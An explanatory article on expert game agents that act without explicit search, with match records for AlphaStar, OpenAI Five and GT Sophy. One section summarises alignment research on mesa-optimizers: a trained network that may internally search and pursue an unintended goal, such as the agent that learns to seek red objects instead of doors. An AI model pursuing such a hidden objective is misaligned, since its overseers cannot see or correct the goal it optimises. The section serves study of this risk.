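# Expert-level game agents that play without explicit search

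## What playing without search means

For most of the history of computer chess, the strong programs won by search. Before each move they generated possible continuations, scored the positions at the end of them and played the move that led to the best result. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way, and so does Stockfish, a leading free chess engine. More recently, several research teams have built agents that play at the level of top humans without search. A neural network takes in the current situation, and the agent acts on the network's output. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, can play chess this way. AlphaStar does the same in the strategy game StarCraft II, OpenAI Five in the team battle game Dota 2, and GT Sophy in the racing simulator Gran Turismo.

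A game agent is *searchless* if it runs no programmed search deeper than one move when it chooses an action, regardless of how its developers trained it. This definition is troublesome because it includes programs that look one move ahead, which some people would say is search, and networks that learned to play by copying a search engine.

### Policies, value functions and ratings

A *policy* is the part of an agent that chooses an action in a given situation, often by assigning a probability to each possible action. A *value function* estimates how good a position is, for instance the probability of winning from it. One network can supply both, as in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as (**p**,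 v) = f(s). The network takes a board position s and outputs a list **p** of move probabilities and a number v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

*Explicit search* is a programmed procedure that generates possible future positions at decision time, evaluates them and compares the results before the agent acts. Because an engineer wrote this procedure, anyone with the source code can find it and switch it off.

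Researchers usually compare agents in Elo points. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 per game, and so should score about 76 points in 100 games. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the pool of players whose games produced them. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating of 2895 for its largest chess network in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but 2299, almost 600 points lower, against bots on the same site. Ratings from FIDE, the world chess federation, come from another pool. According to a guess in *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster-level chess*, a post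 on the forum LessWrong, Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above FIDE ratings for the same skill. One commenter there added that a player without tree search does not improve with more time to think. A rating from fast games against humans therefore probably overstates how strong a searchless agent would be on a slower clock, since its human opponents would improve.

### How Monte Carlo tree search picks a move

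The form of search that matters most for learned game agents is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, give it most of the credit for computer Go's rise from weak amateur play in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015. The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves, and each *simulation* extends the tree a little. In AlphaZero's version, a simulation runs as follows:

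1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. At every fork it favours moves with a high average value so far, a high probability from the policy and few previous visits.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The network scores that position and supplies probabilities for the moves that lead on from it. Older versions of MCTS played the game out to the end with a quick, crude policy instead and used the final result.
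4. **Backup.** The program carries the score back up the path to the root and updates the average value and the visit count of each move along it.

When time or the simulation budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits at the root. Sutton and Barto explain that a program might choose by visit count rather than by highest average because a single outlier can inflate the average of a move with few visits.

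Search can lead a program to play a different move from the one its policy network rates highest. In each simulation, a common selection rule picks the move with the highest value of Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n), where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, n is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that c is 1, values run from 0 to 1, and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has P = 0.6, 60 visits and an average of 0.50. Move B has P = 0.3, 30 visits and an average of 0.55. A scores 0.50 + 6/61, about 0.60, and B scores 0.55 + 3/31, about 0.65, so the next simulation explores B. If the averages hold, B overtakes A in visits within another hundred simulations and the program plays B, although the policy alone would have played A.

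Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish at the time. At a minute per move, AlphaZero would search nearly five million positions for each move, while a policy without search evaluates only one.

### Planning at the board and planning beforehand

MCTS is an example of what Sutton and Barto call *decision-time planning*. The agent starts computing when it reaches a new position, chooses one action, and then typically discards the intermediate results. In *background planning*, the agent uses a model of the game beforehand to improve a policy or value function across many situations. It can then choose an action from that policy or value function without further planning.

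Their example of the difference is a simple learning agent that has to find its way through a maze of 47 squares. Between real steps, it can rehearse simulated steps using a model it has built from its own experience. With no rehearsal, it took about 25 attempts to reach near-optimal performance. With five rehearsed steps per real step it took about five attempts, and with 50 it took three. All of these agents choose their moves by looking up stored values, so someone who watched only the finished agents could not tell which of them had planned.

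The choice between decision-time and background planning depends partly on how quickly the agent must act. Sutton and Barto recommend decision-time planning where the agent can wait, as in chess, where a move can take seconds or minutes, and background planning where it must respond at once. The choice also depends on how unfamiliar the situations will be. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) write in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that decision-time methods often adapt fast to new scenarios, while background methods are brittle, like agents that never plan, when test conditions differ from training. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) found that the simplest versions of the two perform similarly, and that modern decision-time methods perform as well as or better than modern background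 ones. So there is some reason to expect agents to play worse without search at move time, but no reason to expect the same loss in every setting.

### Borderline cases

| Way of choosing a move | What runs before each move | Explicit search? |
|---|---|---|
| Single forward pass of a policy | One network evaluation | No |
| One-ply lookahead | One evaluation per legal move, roughly 30 in chess | Borderline |
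| Recurrent network with memory | One evaluation, which also takes in an internal state left over from earlier moves | No, but learned computation can continue across moves |
| Full tree search, such as MCTS | Hundreds to millions of evaluations, many moves deep | Yes |

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five use recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. A network of fixed depth can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, but with memory it could in principle store a partial result and continue a longer calculation at the next step. These agents still count as playing without explicit search because no programmer wrote such a calculation.

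One-ply lookahead is harder to place (a *ply* is one move by one player). Ruoss and colleagues built three kinds of chess policy and described all of them as free of explicit search. One picks the move to which the network assigns the highest probability:

a = argmax P(a | s)

Another feeds the network the position together with each legal move in turn, and plays the move with the highest predicted value:

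a = argmax Q(s, a)

The remaining policy uses the rules of chess to produce the position s′ that follows each legal move. It has the network evaluate every s′ from the opponent's side, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off:

a = argmin V(s′)

That last procedure closely fits the definition of explicit search, since it generates future positions, evaluates them and compares the results. Sutton and Barto's textbook supports those who object to the "searchless" label. It classes the comparison of predicted next states as the "simplest, and almost degenerate" example of decision-time planning, and describes deeper tree search as the same greedy choice extended beyond one step. On this view, searching one ply differs from searching twenty only in degree. The policy that scores moves directly falls outside the definition only because it doesn't generate positions, though it does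 the same job with the same number of evaluations.

Looking one ply ahead can still count as playing without search because it leaves out most of what makes search powerful. The program never tries out the opponent's answer. If a capture wins a queen but allows checkmate two moves later, only the network's own estimate can reflect the danger. More thinking time does not help either, since the program stops once it has scored every legal move. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that develops an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, likewise describes a test of value networks "without search" in which the engine evaluates the position after every legal move (Lc0, 2024).

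Looking one move ahead goes with a real difference in strength, whatever it is called. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's network reached 1777 Elo when it chose moves from a single pass of its policy, the purer form of searchless play, and 1992 when it compared values one move ahead. By the Elo formula, the one-ply version should score about 78 points in 100 games against the policy version. Leela's network reached 2292 and 2418 with the same two methods, respectively. The Lc0 project puts the typical advantage on chess puzzles at about 150 Elo, though play is slower. These gaps don't isolate the effect of one ply of lookahead, because the policy and the value estimate also had different training targets. But they are large enough that anyone reporting a searchless agent's strength should also say which method it used.

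### Three separate questions

Arguments about searchless play often conflate three independent questions: whether the agent searches when it chooses a move, whether its training involved search at all, and whether its network has learned to look ahead internally.

An agent's source code shows whether it searches at move time. The chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues do not search, leaving aside whether looking one ply ahead counts as search.

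An agent that plays without search may still have been trained with it. Those same transformers learned from values that Stockfish had computed by search, and AlphaZero's policy learned to match the output of its own MCTS. The results of that search remain in the weights even when the agent doesn't search at move time. Hamrick and colleagues distinguish three uses of search: producing the targets from which a network learns, choosing the moves that generate the training games, and choosing moves in the finished agent. A developer can turn each of these on or off separately.

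It is impossible to tell from the code or the training record whether a network looks ahead internally. A network might have learned to represent its own next move, the opponent's reply and the move after that, and to use them to choose its present move within one forward pass. This would hardly count as planning under the usual definition in reinforcement learning, which requires an agent to consult an explicit model of the world. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops that requirement, so an agent whose designers gave it no world model can still qualify as a planner. Evidence of learned look-ahead has to come mainly from inside the network, because strong play could also result from a very large store of good heuristics.

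### Why alignment researchers ask what search is worth

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, owes much of its interest in search to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it to keep water in a bottle was. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good network parameters. When training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a *mesa-optimizer*.

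Nobody directly chooses the mesa-optimizer's objective. Training selects for behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. A system that searches can competently pursue the wrong goal in situations its training never covered.

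One response is to keep mesa-optimizers from arising. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that narrow training tasks or a penalty on the time a network takes to compute its answer might help. The most extreme version is to build systems that do not search or plan, either in their code or in their weights. Whether anyone would adopt such a safeguard depends on how much capability it sacrifices. Games are among the few places where researchers can measure that loss, because the rules are fixed, search can be turned off, and Elo ratings show the difference in playing strength.

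In 2019 the expected price looked high. Hubinger and colleagues thought that games such as chess and Go were arguably solvable only with optimization at move time, and that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search for itself. A toy model lies behind this. Let P be the total optimization effort available in training, N the number of situations that each need a different policy, x the effort the network spends on a situation when it meets it, and f(x) the training effort needed to produce a network capable of that. Training then favours the x that maximizes

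(P − f(x)) / N + x

As the number of possible positions, N, grows, effort spent preparing answers in advance has to cover more positions, while effort spent computing an answer during play remains just as useful. N is very large in chess, which has far more positions than any training run can cover. Memory should also favor computing during play, since it gives a network more room to compute.

The same paper suggests that built-in search, such as hard-coded MCTS, might reduce the pressure on a network to develop its own search, because the work is already being done elsewhere. Removing the search code to make an agent safer could therefore increase that pressure. If an agent loses little strength without explicit search, either good play needs less search than people thought, or the network has learned to search using its weights, where no one can simply switch the search off.

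In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Hubinger called the definition very mechanistic, and it has to be, because it depends on what happens inside the system. But the 2019 paper acknowledges that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to say whether a given network is one. The paper also leaves open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to have coherent goals. If search isn't necessary, an agent could pursue the wrong goal without it.

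## Developers' reasons for dropping search in real-time games

The developers of AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GT Sophy designed their agents from the start to act from a policy alone, and wrote little about why. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the clearest reason in one sentence of *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the DeepMind paper on AlphaStar. They write that learning without a model of the game "sidesteps the difficulties of search-based methods due to imperfect models". In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) similarly warn that model predictive control, a common planning method in autonomous racing, relies on a model of the car, and that small errors in this model can be catastrophic at the limits of friction.

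The OpenAI Five paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), lists long games, hidden information and huge action spaces as challenges for any AI system, but doesn't present them as reasons to avoid search. Most of the case against search therefore has to come from the properties of the games.

### The obstacles

| | Chess | StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | Gran Turismo (GT Sophy) |
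|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Seconds to minutes | 0.37 s on average | 0.133 s | 0.1 s |
| Decisions per game | About 80 | Thousands | About 20,000 | 600 a minute |
| Choices per decision | About 35 | About 10^26 | 8,000 to 80,000 per hero | Two continuous controls |
| Hidden information | None | Yes | Yes | Very little |

Unlike a chess position, the state of a real-time game keeps changing while the program computes its next move. OpenAI Five's actions reach the game one step after the observation they are based on, so it reacts to unexpected events 167 to 267 milliseconds late. AlphaStar acts on a frame about 110 milliseconds after receiving it. Any search would add to these delays, and the position it started from would be out of date by the time it finished.

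The more decisions a game involves, the less of it a search of a given depth can cover. Looking 20 moves ahead covers a quarter of a typical chess game, while looking 20 steps ahead in Dota 2 covers 2.7 seconds of a match that lasts about 45 minutes.

Each step also offers too many possible actions to compare one by one. An AlphaStar action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game next. The policy picks these parts one at a time, each based on those already chosen, rather than listing all 10^26 combinations. GT Sophy has only two controls, steering and a combined throttle and brake, but each can take any value from −1 to 1. Even with only ten settings for each control, a planner would have to consider 100 combinations per step and 10^20 sequences for one second of driving.

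Hidden information makes search harder in StarCraft and Dota. Players see only what is near their own side's units and buildings, so a search would have to start from guesses about the rest of the map. A search also needs a value function to score positions, and AlphaStar's value function took the opponent's observations as an input during training. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this input won 82% of games, while agents trained without it won 22%. But no player has the opponent's view during a real match, so a search could not have used this value function without changes.

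Players in these games also act at the same time. A search that alternated between moves and replies, as in chess, would let one side respond to a choice it could not yet have seen. As in rock-paper-scissors, the best policy may be to randomize, which a search for the single best move cannot discover. The developers emphasize this problem less than the others, although Vinyals and colleagues note that StarCraft strategies can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

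Finally, a search needs a simulator that it can copy mid-game and run much faster than the game. Gran Turismo runs only on PlayStations and only in real time, so Wurman and colleagues could speed up training only by using more consoles and putting up to 20 of the agent's cars on each. OpenAI ran its Dota 2 training games at about half real-time speed, because more games then fit on the same machines. Even a fast engine would not be enough in games with hidden information, because it works from the full state of the game, which no player knows. To look ahead, an agent has to learn its own, imperfect model of what it will see next.

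### A time budget for Dota 2

According to its published figures, OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so any search would have had to fit into about 0.133 seconds per decision.

The GPU time needed for one network evaluation can be estimated from the size of the training system. Training used about a million steps of play per second, each roughly once. Between 500 and 1,440 GPUs ran the policy to generate those steps, so each GPU made some 700 to 2,000 evaluations a second, or about one per millisecond, if one evaluation means choosing actions for all five heroes.

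At that rate, about 133 evaluations fit into one decision on one GPU. AlphaZero, which ran on different hardware and reportedly searched 80,000 positions a second, would search more than 10,000 chess positions in the same time, and chess players usually have far longer per move. The Dota estimate is also generous, because the GPUs reached this speed by processing about 60 inputs at once, whereas a tree search has to wait for some results before it can choose what to examine next. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to compute what each action leads to.

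How far ahead 133 evaluations reach depends on how many alternatives the search tries at each step:

| Search | Steps ahead | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten candidate actions per step, one GPU | 2 | 0.27 s |
| Two candidate actions per step, one GPU | 6 | 0.8 s |
| Ten candidate actions per step, 1,000 GPUs | 5 | 0.67 s |
| The policy's first choice only, one GPU | 133 | 18 s |

With ten candidates at each step, looking two steps ahead takes 10 + 100 = 110 evaluations, and a third step would take another 1,000. A thousand times more hardware would add only three steps. The last row covers the most steps but includes no comparison of alternatives. None of the rows accounts for what happens if the opponents choose differently.

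OpenAI Five had to account for much more distant events. Berner and colleagues continued training a trained agent with longer *reward horizons*, the span of game time over which future rewards count. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. Six minutes is 2,700 steps. A search would not have to reach that far, since a value function can score the positions where it stops, as in chess programs, which stop long before checkmate. But two steps of Dota probably change a position much less than two moves of chess do, so the value function would have to score positions that differ less.

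Searching over longer steps would help more than faster chips. Suppose the agent chose among ten plans every five seconds, and a learned model could predict the result of a plan in one evaluation. Five seconds of computing would allow about 5,000 evaluations, enough to look three plans, or 15 seconds, ahead. The main limit would then be the quality of the model rather than computing time.

### Attempts to put search back

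Before AlphaStar, many bots for the original game, StarCraft: Brood War, combined hand-written rules with techniques such as search. According to Vinyals and colleagues, none had beaten even high-level casual players. This is weak evidence against search, because the other parts of these bots were also poor.

DeepMind ran a much better test in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), training StarCraft II agents only on recordings of human games. One agent learned to imitate the human players, to predict who would win, and to predict how its own internal summary of the game would change after an action. The researchers used this last ability as a learned model for running MCTS during play. Because there were too many possible actions to search, MCTS considered only a few sampled from the policy. It improved only the type of action and the delay before the next one, while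 the policy learned by imitation still chose the units and targets.

Search raised this agent from 1425 to 1578 Elo, so it should score about 71 points in 100 games against the version without search. Its robustness score, based on its least favourable match-up, rose from 30% to 50%. With search, it was the best of the six agents that the team trained for the benchmark, although it took longer to choose its actions. But an agent that never searched, and instead improved its policy by reinforcement learning on the same recordings, achieved nearly all of the same Elo gain, reaching 1563.

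Using search to train the policy failed because the policy collapsed onto a few actions whose value the network overestimated. When the team trained a new network on moves chosen by search and then ran search on top of it, the combination performed worse than the new network alone. The team thinks this probably happened because search finds actions that are rare in the human games, where the value estimates are wrong and often too high. A search for the highest score tends to pick these overestimated actions.

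On the same scale, the final AlphaStar scored 2968 without search, almost 1,400 points above the best searching agent. The gap doesn't measure the value of search, because AlphaStar also used several orders of magnitude more computing power, learned by playing as well as from recordings, and had a separate network for each of the game's three races. As of 2023, nobody had tested search on a StarCraft agent that strong in this benchmark.

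More recent work has added look-ahead to language models that play StarCraft II. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what the player will see five seconds after a given action. The language model proposes an action, then keeps or changes it based on the forecast. In one case, it proposed a building that raises the limit on army size. The forecast showed that the building would use up most of the player's minerals while there was still plenty of room under the limit, so the language model trained a worker instead. This falls short of full search because the agent forecasts only one future instead of comparing several.

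With a 32-billion-parameter language model, the win rate rose from 20% to 50%, from 25% to 40%, and from 20% to 50% against three levels of the game's built-in AI. Each rate is based on 20 games, so the gains were only three to six extra wins per level. Tests with a smaller model help separate the causes. It won none of its 20 games alone, one when it could reconsider its action without a forecast, two with forecasts from an untrained model, and four with forecasts from the trained one. These results fit the idea that accurate forecasts help, but each differs from the next by only one or two wins.

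Two of the obstacles described above arose in the same experiments. The smaller agent took 11.6 seconds per decision with forecasts and 2.0 seconds without, and the researchers paused the game while it decided. Forecasts of the player's own side were good, but forecasts of enemy units' positions were slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to hidden information, and giving the model a few earlier observations helped only a little.

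In Gran Turismo, researchers have put a planner on top of GT Sophy itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, wanted the agent to obey extra constraints without retraining it. Their planner first uses GT Sophy's policy and a learned model of the car to predict a short stretch of driving. It then tries many random variations of those actions and scores each one by

S = Σ γ^t · (r(x_t, u_t) + ω · log π(u_t | x_t))

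Here x_t is the predicted state at step t, u_t the action, r the reward for meeting the new constraint, and π the probability that GT Sophy's policy gives to the action. The weight ω sets how closely the plan must stick to GT Sophy's driving, and γ discounts later steps. The planner averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with high scores, and plans again as the car moves. It successfully changed how the agent drove, which shows that planning with a learned model can work even in a game without a fast simulator. But the planner was designed to make GT Sophy follow new rules, so this result is only weak evidence on whether planning would make it faster.

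Robotics researchers have handled large action spaces and imperfect models in similar ways. *WorldPlanner* (2025) runs MCTS on real robots with a learned model that predicts what the camera will see, and a second network proposes a manageable set of movements to try. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) also searches a tree of actions proposed by a policy, and keeps the tree shallow so that the model's errors do not accumulate.

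### Why impractical does not mean useless

The obstacles are good reasons to think search was impractical for these teams, but few of them are permanent. Search can handle enormous action spaces by considering only a handful of actions sampled from the policy, and learned models can replace a missing simulator. MuZero, the DeepMind system whose method *AlphaStar Unplugged* adapts, appeared in *Nature* in 2020, a year after AlphaStar. Hidden information and simultaneous moves require different algorithms rather than faster ones, and poker programs already had such algorithms by then.

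OpenAI did use search for choosing heroes, the one part of Dota 2 where the obstacles are absent. Before a match, the teams take turns choosing heroes in full view of each other, with time to think. A pool of 17 heroes allows 4,900,896 pairs of line-ups, few enough for OpenAI to compute OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning for every one. OpenAI Five then chose each hero using a minimax search, which assumes the opponent makes the best reply. In the first game against the world champions, its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the humans' first pick.

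GT Sophy's mistakes also suggest that looking ahead could have helped. Wurman and colleagues report that the agent takes the first chance to overtake on a straight, even when the opponent will have enough road left to use the slipstream and pass it back. It also fights to pass cars that are about to slow down for a penalty, where a human might wait. A planner that predicted the next several seconds well might avoid both errors, though a better-trained policy might too.

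None of the three teams reports adding search to its finished agent and measuring the difference. Their results can show that an agent does not need search to play these games at a very high level, but not that search would have added nothing. The gain from search in *AlphaStar Unplugged* doesn't show whether search would have helped these agents either, because the gain could shrink or grow with a stronger agent. A stronger policy leaves fewer mistakes for search to correct, while a more accurate value function makes search more reliable.

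## Match records of AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GT Sophy

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GT Sophy all beat players at or near the top of their games by choosing actions directly from a trained network. Their records vary in strength because the agents played different numbers of games, under different handicaps, against opponents with different chances to prepare. No team entered a version with search, so the records don't show how much search would have improved the agents' play.

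### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, with different units and strategies. At each step AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings with their health, position and other attributes, a coarse map, and totals such as its resources. A transformer processes the list, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, combines the result with a memory of earlier steps. The network has 139 million weights but uses only 55 million during a match, partly because its value functions are used only in training. It played its matches on a single consumer graphics card.

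Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's network to predict each human action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

AlphaStar continued to use human games during reinforcement learning. Its main reward was for winning, but it was penalized when its choices drifted from those of the imitation policy, and it sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy from a human game. In a smaller version of the experiment, an agent that learned without human data reached only 149 Elo, well below the game's built-in "very easy" bot at 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and the full combination reached 1540. Much of AlphaStar's strategic knowledge therefore came from people.

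Playing only against its latest self would have been a poor way to improve on this, because an agent can learn to beat its current version while forgetting how to beat older ones. DeepMind's solution was *league training*, in which agents play against a growing collection of saved opponents. An agent A meets a saved opponent B with a probability proportional to f(P[A beats B]), and one choice of f is

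f(x) = (1 − x)^p

Suppose p is 2. An opponent that A beats half the time then has a weight of 0.25, and one that A beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01, so A meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. The league contained three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents**, one per race, are the ones that later played humans. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on saved opponents picked by this rule, and 15% on opponents that they could no longer beat or that had exposed their weaknesses.
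- **Main exploiters** trained mostly against the current main agents, to find flaws in them.
- **League exploiters** trained against every saved player, to find strategies that nobody in the league could handle.

An exploiter's purpose was to expose a weakness that the main agents would then learn to fix, so it didn't have to be a good all-round player. The team regularly reset exploiters to the imitation policy so that they would find new weaknesses. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and produced almost 900 saved players. In the smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent from 1540 to 1824 Elo. Pure self-play reached almost the same Elo as the mixture without exploiters, but its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

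For the official test, the team limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, as people do. It averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on the race, while human players averaged between 234 and 317. AlphaStar still had some advantages, since it could select any group of units at once and its interface gave it details that humans have to remember or infer, such as the time before an enemy unit can attack again. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised the team and is one of the paper's authors, judged the conditions fair.

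AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's online service, which uses its own Elo-like rating:

| Race | After imitation | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

All three final ratings fall in Grandmaster, the top league, and put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. But each rating is based on only 30 games, so chance could easily move it by about 130 points either way. The ratings also fall short of superhuman play. Wünsch had a rating of about 6,336. Under Blizzard's model, a player rated r₁ beats a player rated r₂ with probability Φ((r₁ − r₂)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Protoss agent should therefore win about 46 games in 100 against someone with Wünsch's rating, and the Zerg agent about 19.

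AlphaStar's best-known result is an earlier one, a combined 10–0 score against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018. That version could see the map without moving a camera, could act more often, and played only one race on one map. Wünsch was also not playing his usual race. An early version that used a camera lost a rematch against Komincz.

AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net could not prepare for it because it played anonymously, which made the test fair in one way but also easier. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how well the agent would perform against people who played it repeatedly. They stopped the test of a half-trained version early because its anonymity had been compromised after 50 games.

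Once players learned to recognise AlphaStar's accounts, they published analyses of its games. One experienced follower of the game concluded that AlphaStar had a few solid openings for each race and carried them out superbly, but hardly changed its plans in response to the opponent. Its Zerg agent relied on early attacks that were easy to stop if the opponent expected them. In one game, a Terran agent walled in its own new units with buildings. Terran buildings can lift off and move, but the agent destroyed one of them and then started to rebuild it before the units could get out.

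The same observer blamed a lack of reasoning of the form "if I do X, they will do Y", which is roughly what search provides. That is plausible for the walled-in units, where looking a few seconds ahead would have been enough. The weak Zerg play has a simpler explanation, which the observer also gives in part. If the league settled on early Zerg attacks, none of its agents had much practice in long games against Zerg, and more varied training might fix that without search. There is also some evidence that the main agents could adapt, since they steadily improved against 17 strategies they had not met in training, including unusual ones such as an early rush with defensive cannons. But DeepMind chose those strategies in advance, whereas a human opponent can keep looking for one that works.

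### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, one per hero. At every step, each copy received about 16,000 numbers and returned a type of action, such as attacking or casting a spell, with a target and a short delay. The network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in the large LSTM that served as its memory.

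Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five learned almost entirely without human games. It played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. Human knowledge came in through the reward. As well as points for winning, the agent earned points for things that players generally consider good, such as gaining gold or destroying towers, and lost points when its hero died. The team also controlled how selfish each hero was, with a setting called *team spirit*:

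r_i = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·ρ̄

Here ρ_i is the reward hero i earned by itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and r_i is the reward the hero learns from. At τ = 0 each hero learns only from its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five learn from the team's average. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so that heroes first learned individual skills from a clear signal and then learned to cooperate. When Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses, the agent still learned to beat a simple scripted bot consistently, but it needed much more experience.

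OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months. Because the game and the network both changed during that time, OpenAI transferred the learned weights to a new version more than 20 times instead of starting again.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and both sides played without several items that let a player control extra units. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy, which to keep ready for use and which abilities to improve, and they controlled the courier that delivers items. The rules made some slow, strategic decisions that a human player would think about, so the record doesn't show that the network could have made them well. The team believed learned versions would have been stronger but stopped replacing rules once the agent was winning.

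OpenAI Five won 19 of the 24 games that the paper lists against strong or organised human teams. All five losses came in August 2018. It lost both games at The International, Dota's world championship, two of three games against the professional Team Secret, and one game in which the audience had chosen its heroes.

Each of the five losses lasted more than 35 minutes. Early versions of OpenAI Five prioritized group fights over gathering resources, which often won the game quickly but left them unable to recover if the opponents avoided fights and got ahead. Later versions backed off and gathered resources when they were behind. OpenAI Five won all 12 of the listed games after August, ending in April 2019 with a 2–0 win over OG, the reigning world champions, in which the second game took 21 minutes.

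OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena, because two games are little evidence of how an agent copes with unusual play. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, sometimes right after the heroes were chosen. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

OpenAI Five's 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. The paper doesn't describe how these teams won or how many times each one did. If a few teams had found a strategy that worked every time, it would expose a serious weakness that barely affected the overall win rate, since most of the other 3,164 teams would never have tried it. The losses would matter less if they came from strong teams playing well. Players also had only four days to find a winning strategy and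 spread it.

OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of the temporary wall that the hero Earthshaker can create. Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in training games, and the agent assigned a low value to having it in the team, contrary to human players' opinion of the hero.

OpenAI's next experiment shows that an agent can beat world champions and still be far from the best possible play. The company trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. After two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, a difference of more than 670 Elo points. Both agents might have won nearly every game against human teams, which would have hidden this difference. Search could have brought an equally large improvement that was just as hard to see in the match record.

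### GT Sophy

GT Sophy drives in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game for the PlayStation 4. It receives its car's speed, acceleration and tyre loads, the positions and motion of nearby cars, and points marking the edges and centre of the track for about the next six seconds of driving. Its input therefore covers the road ahead, but it doesn't compute the outcomes of different ways of driving it. For its final race, its policy was a network with four hidden layers of 2,048 units and no recurrent memory.

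Wurman and colleagues trained it with an algorithm that they call quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC). The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a value function that estimates the future reward of an action. An ordinary critic predicts the average future reward. QR-SAC's critic predicts 32 points of its probability distribution, so it can represent the fact that the same move sometimes gains a place and sometimes ends in a crash. Leaving out a small bonus for exploration, the training target for point i is

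y_i = R + γ^N · Z_i(s′, a′)

R is the reward collected over the next N steps, s′ is the situation after those steps, a′ is an action the policy would take there, Z_i is the critic's current estimate for point i, and γ discounts later rewards. Without the distribution, GT Sophy would not have been faster than the best human on Lago Maggiore, the track where the humans came closest.

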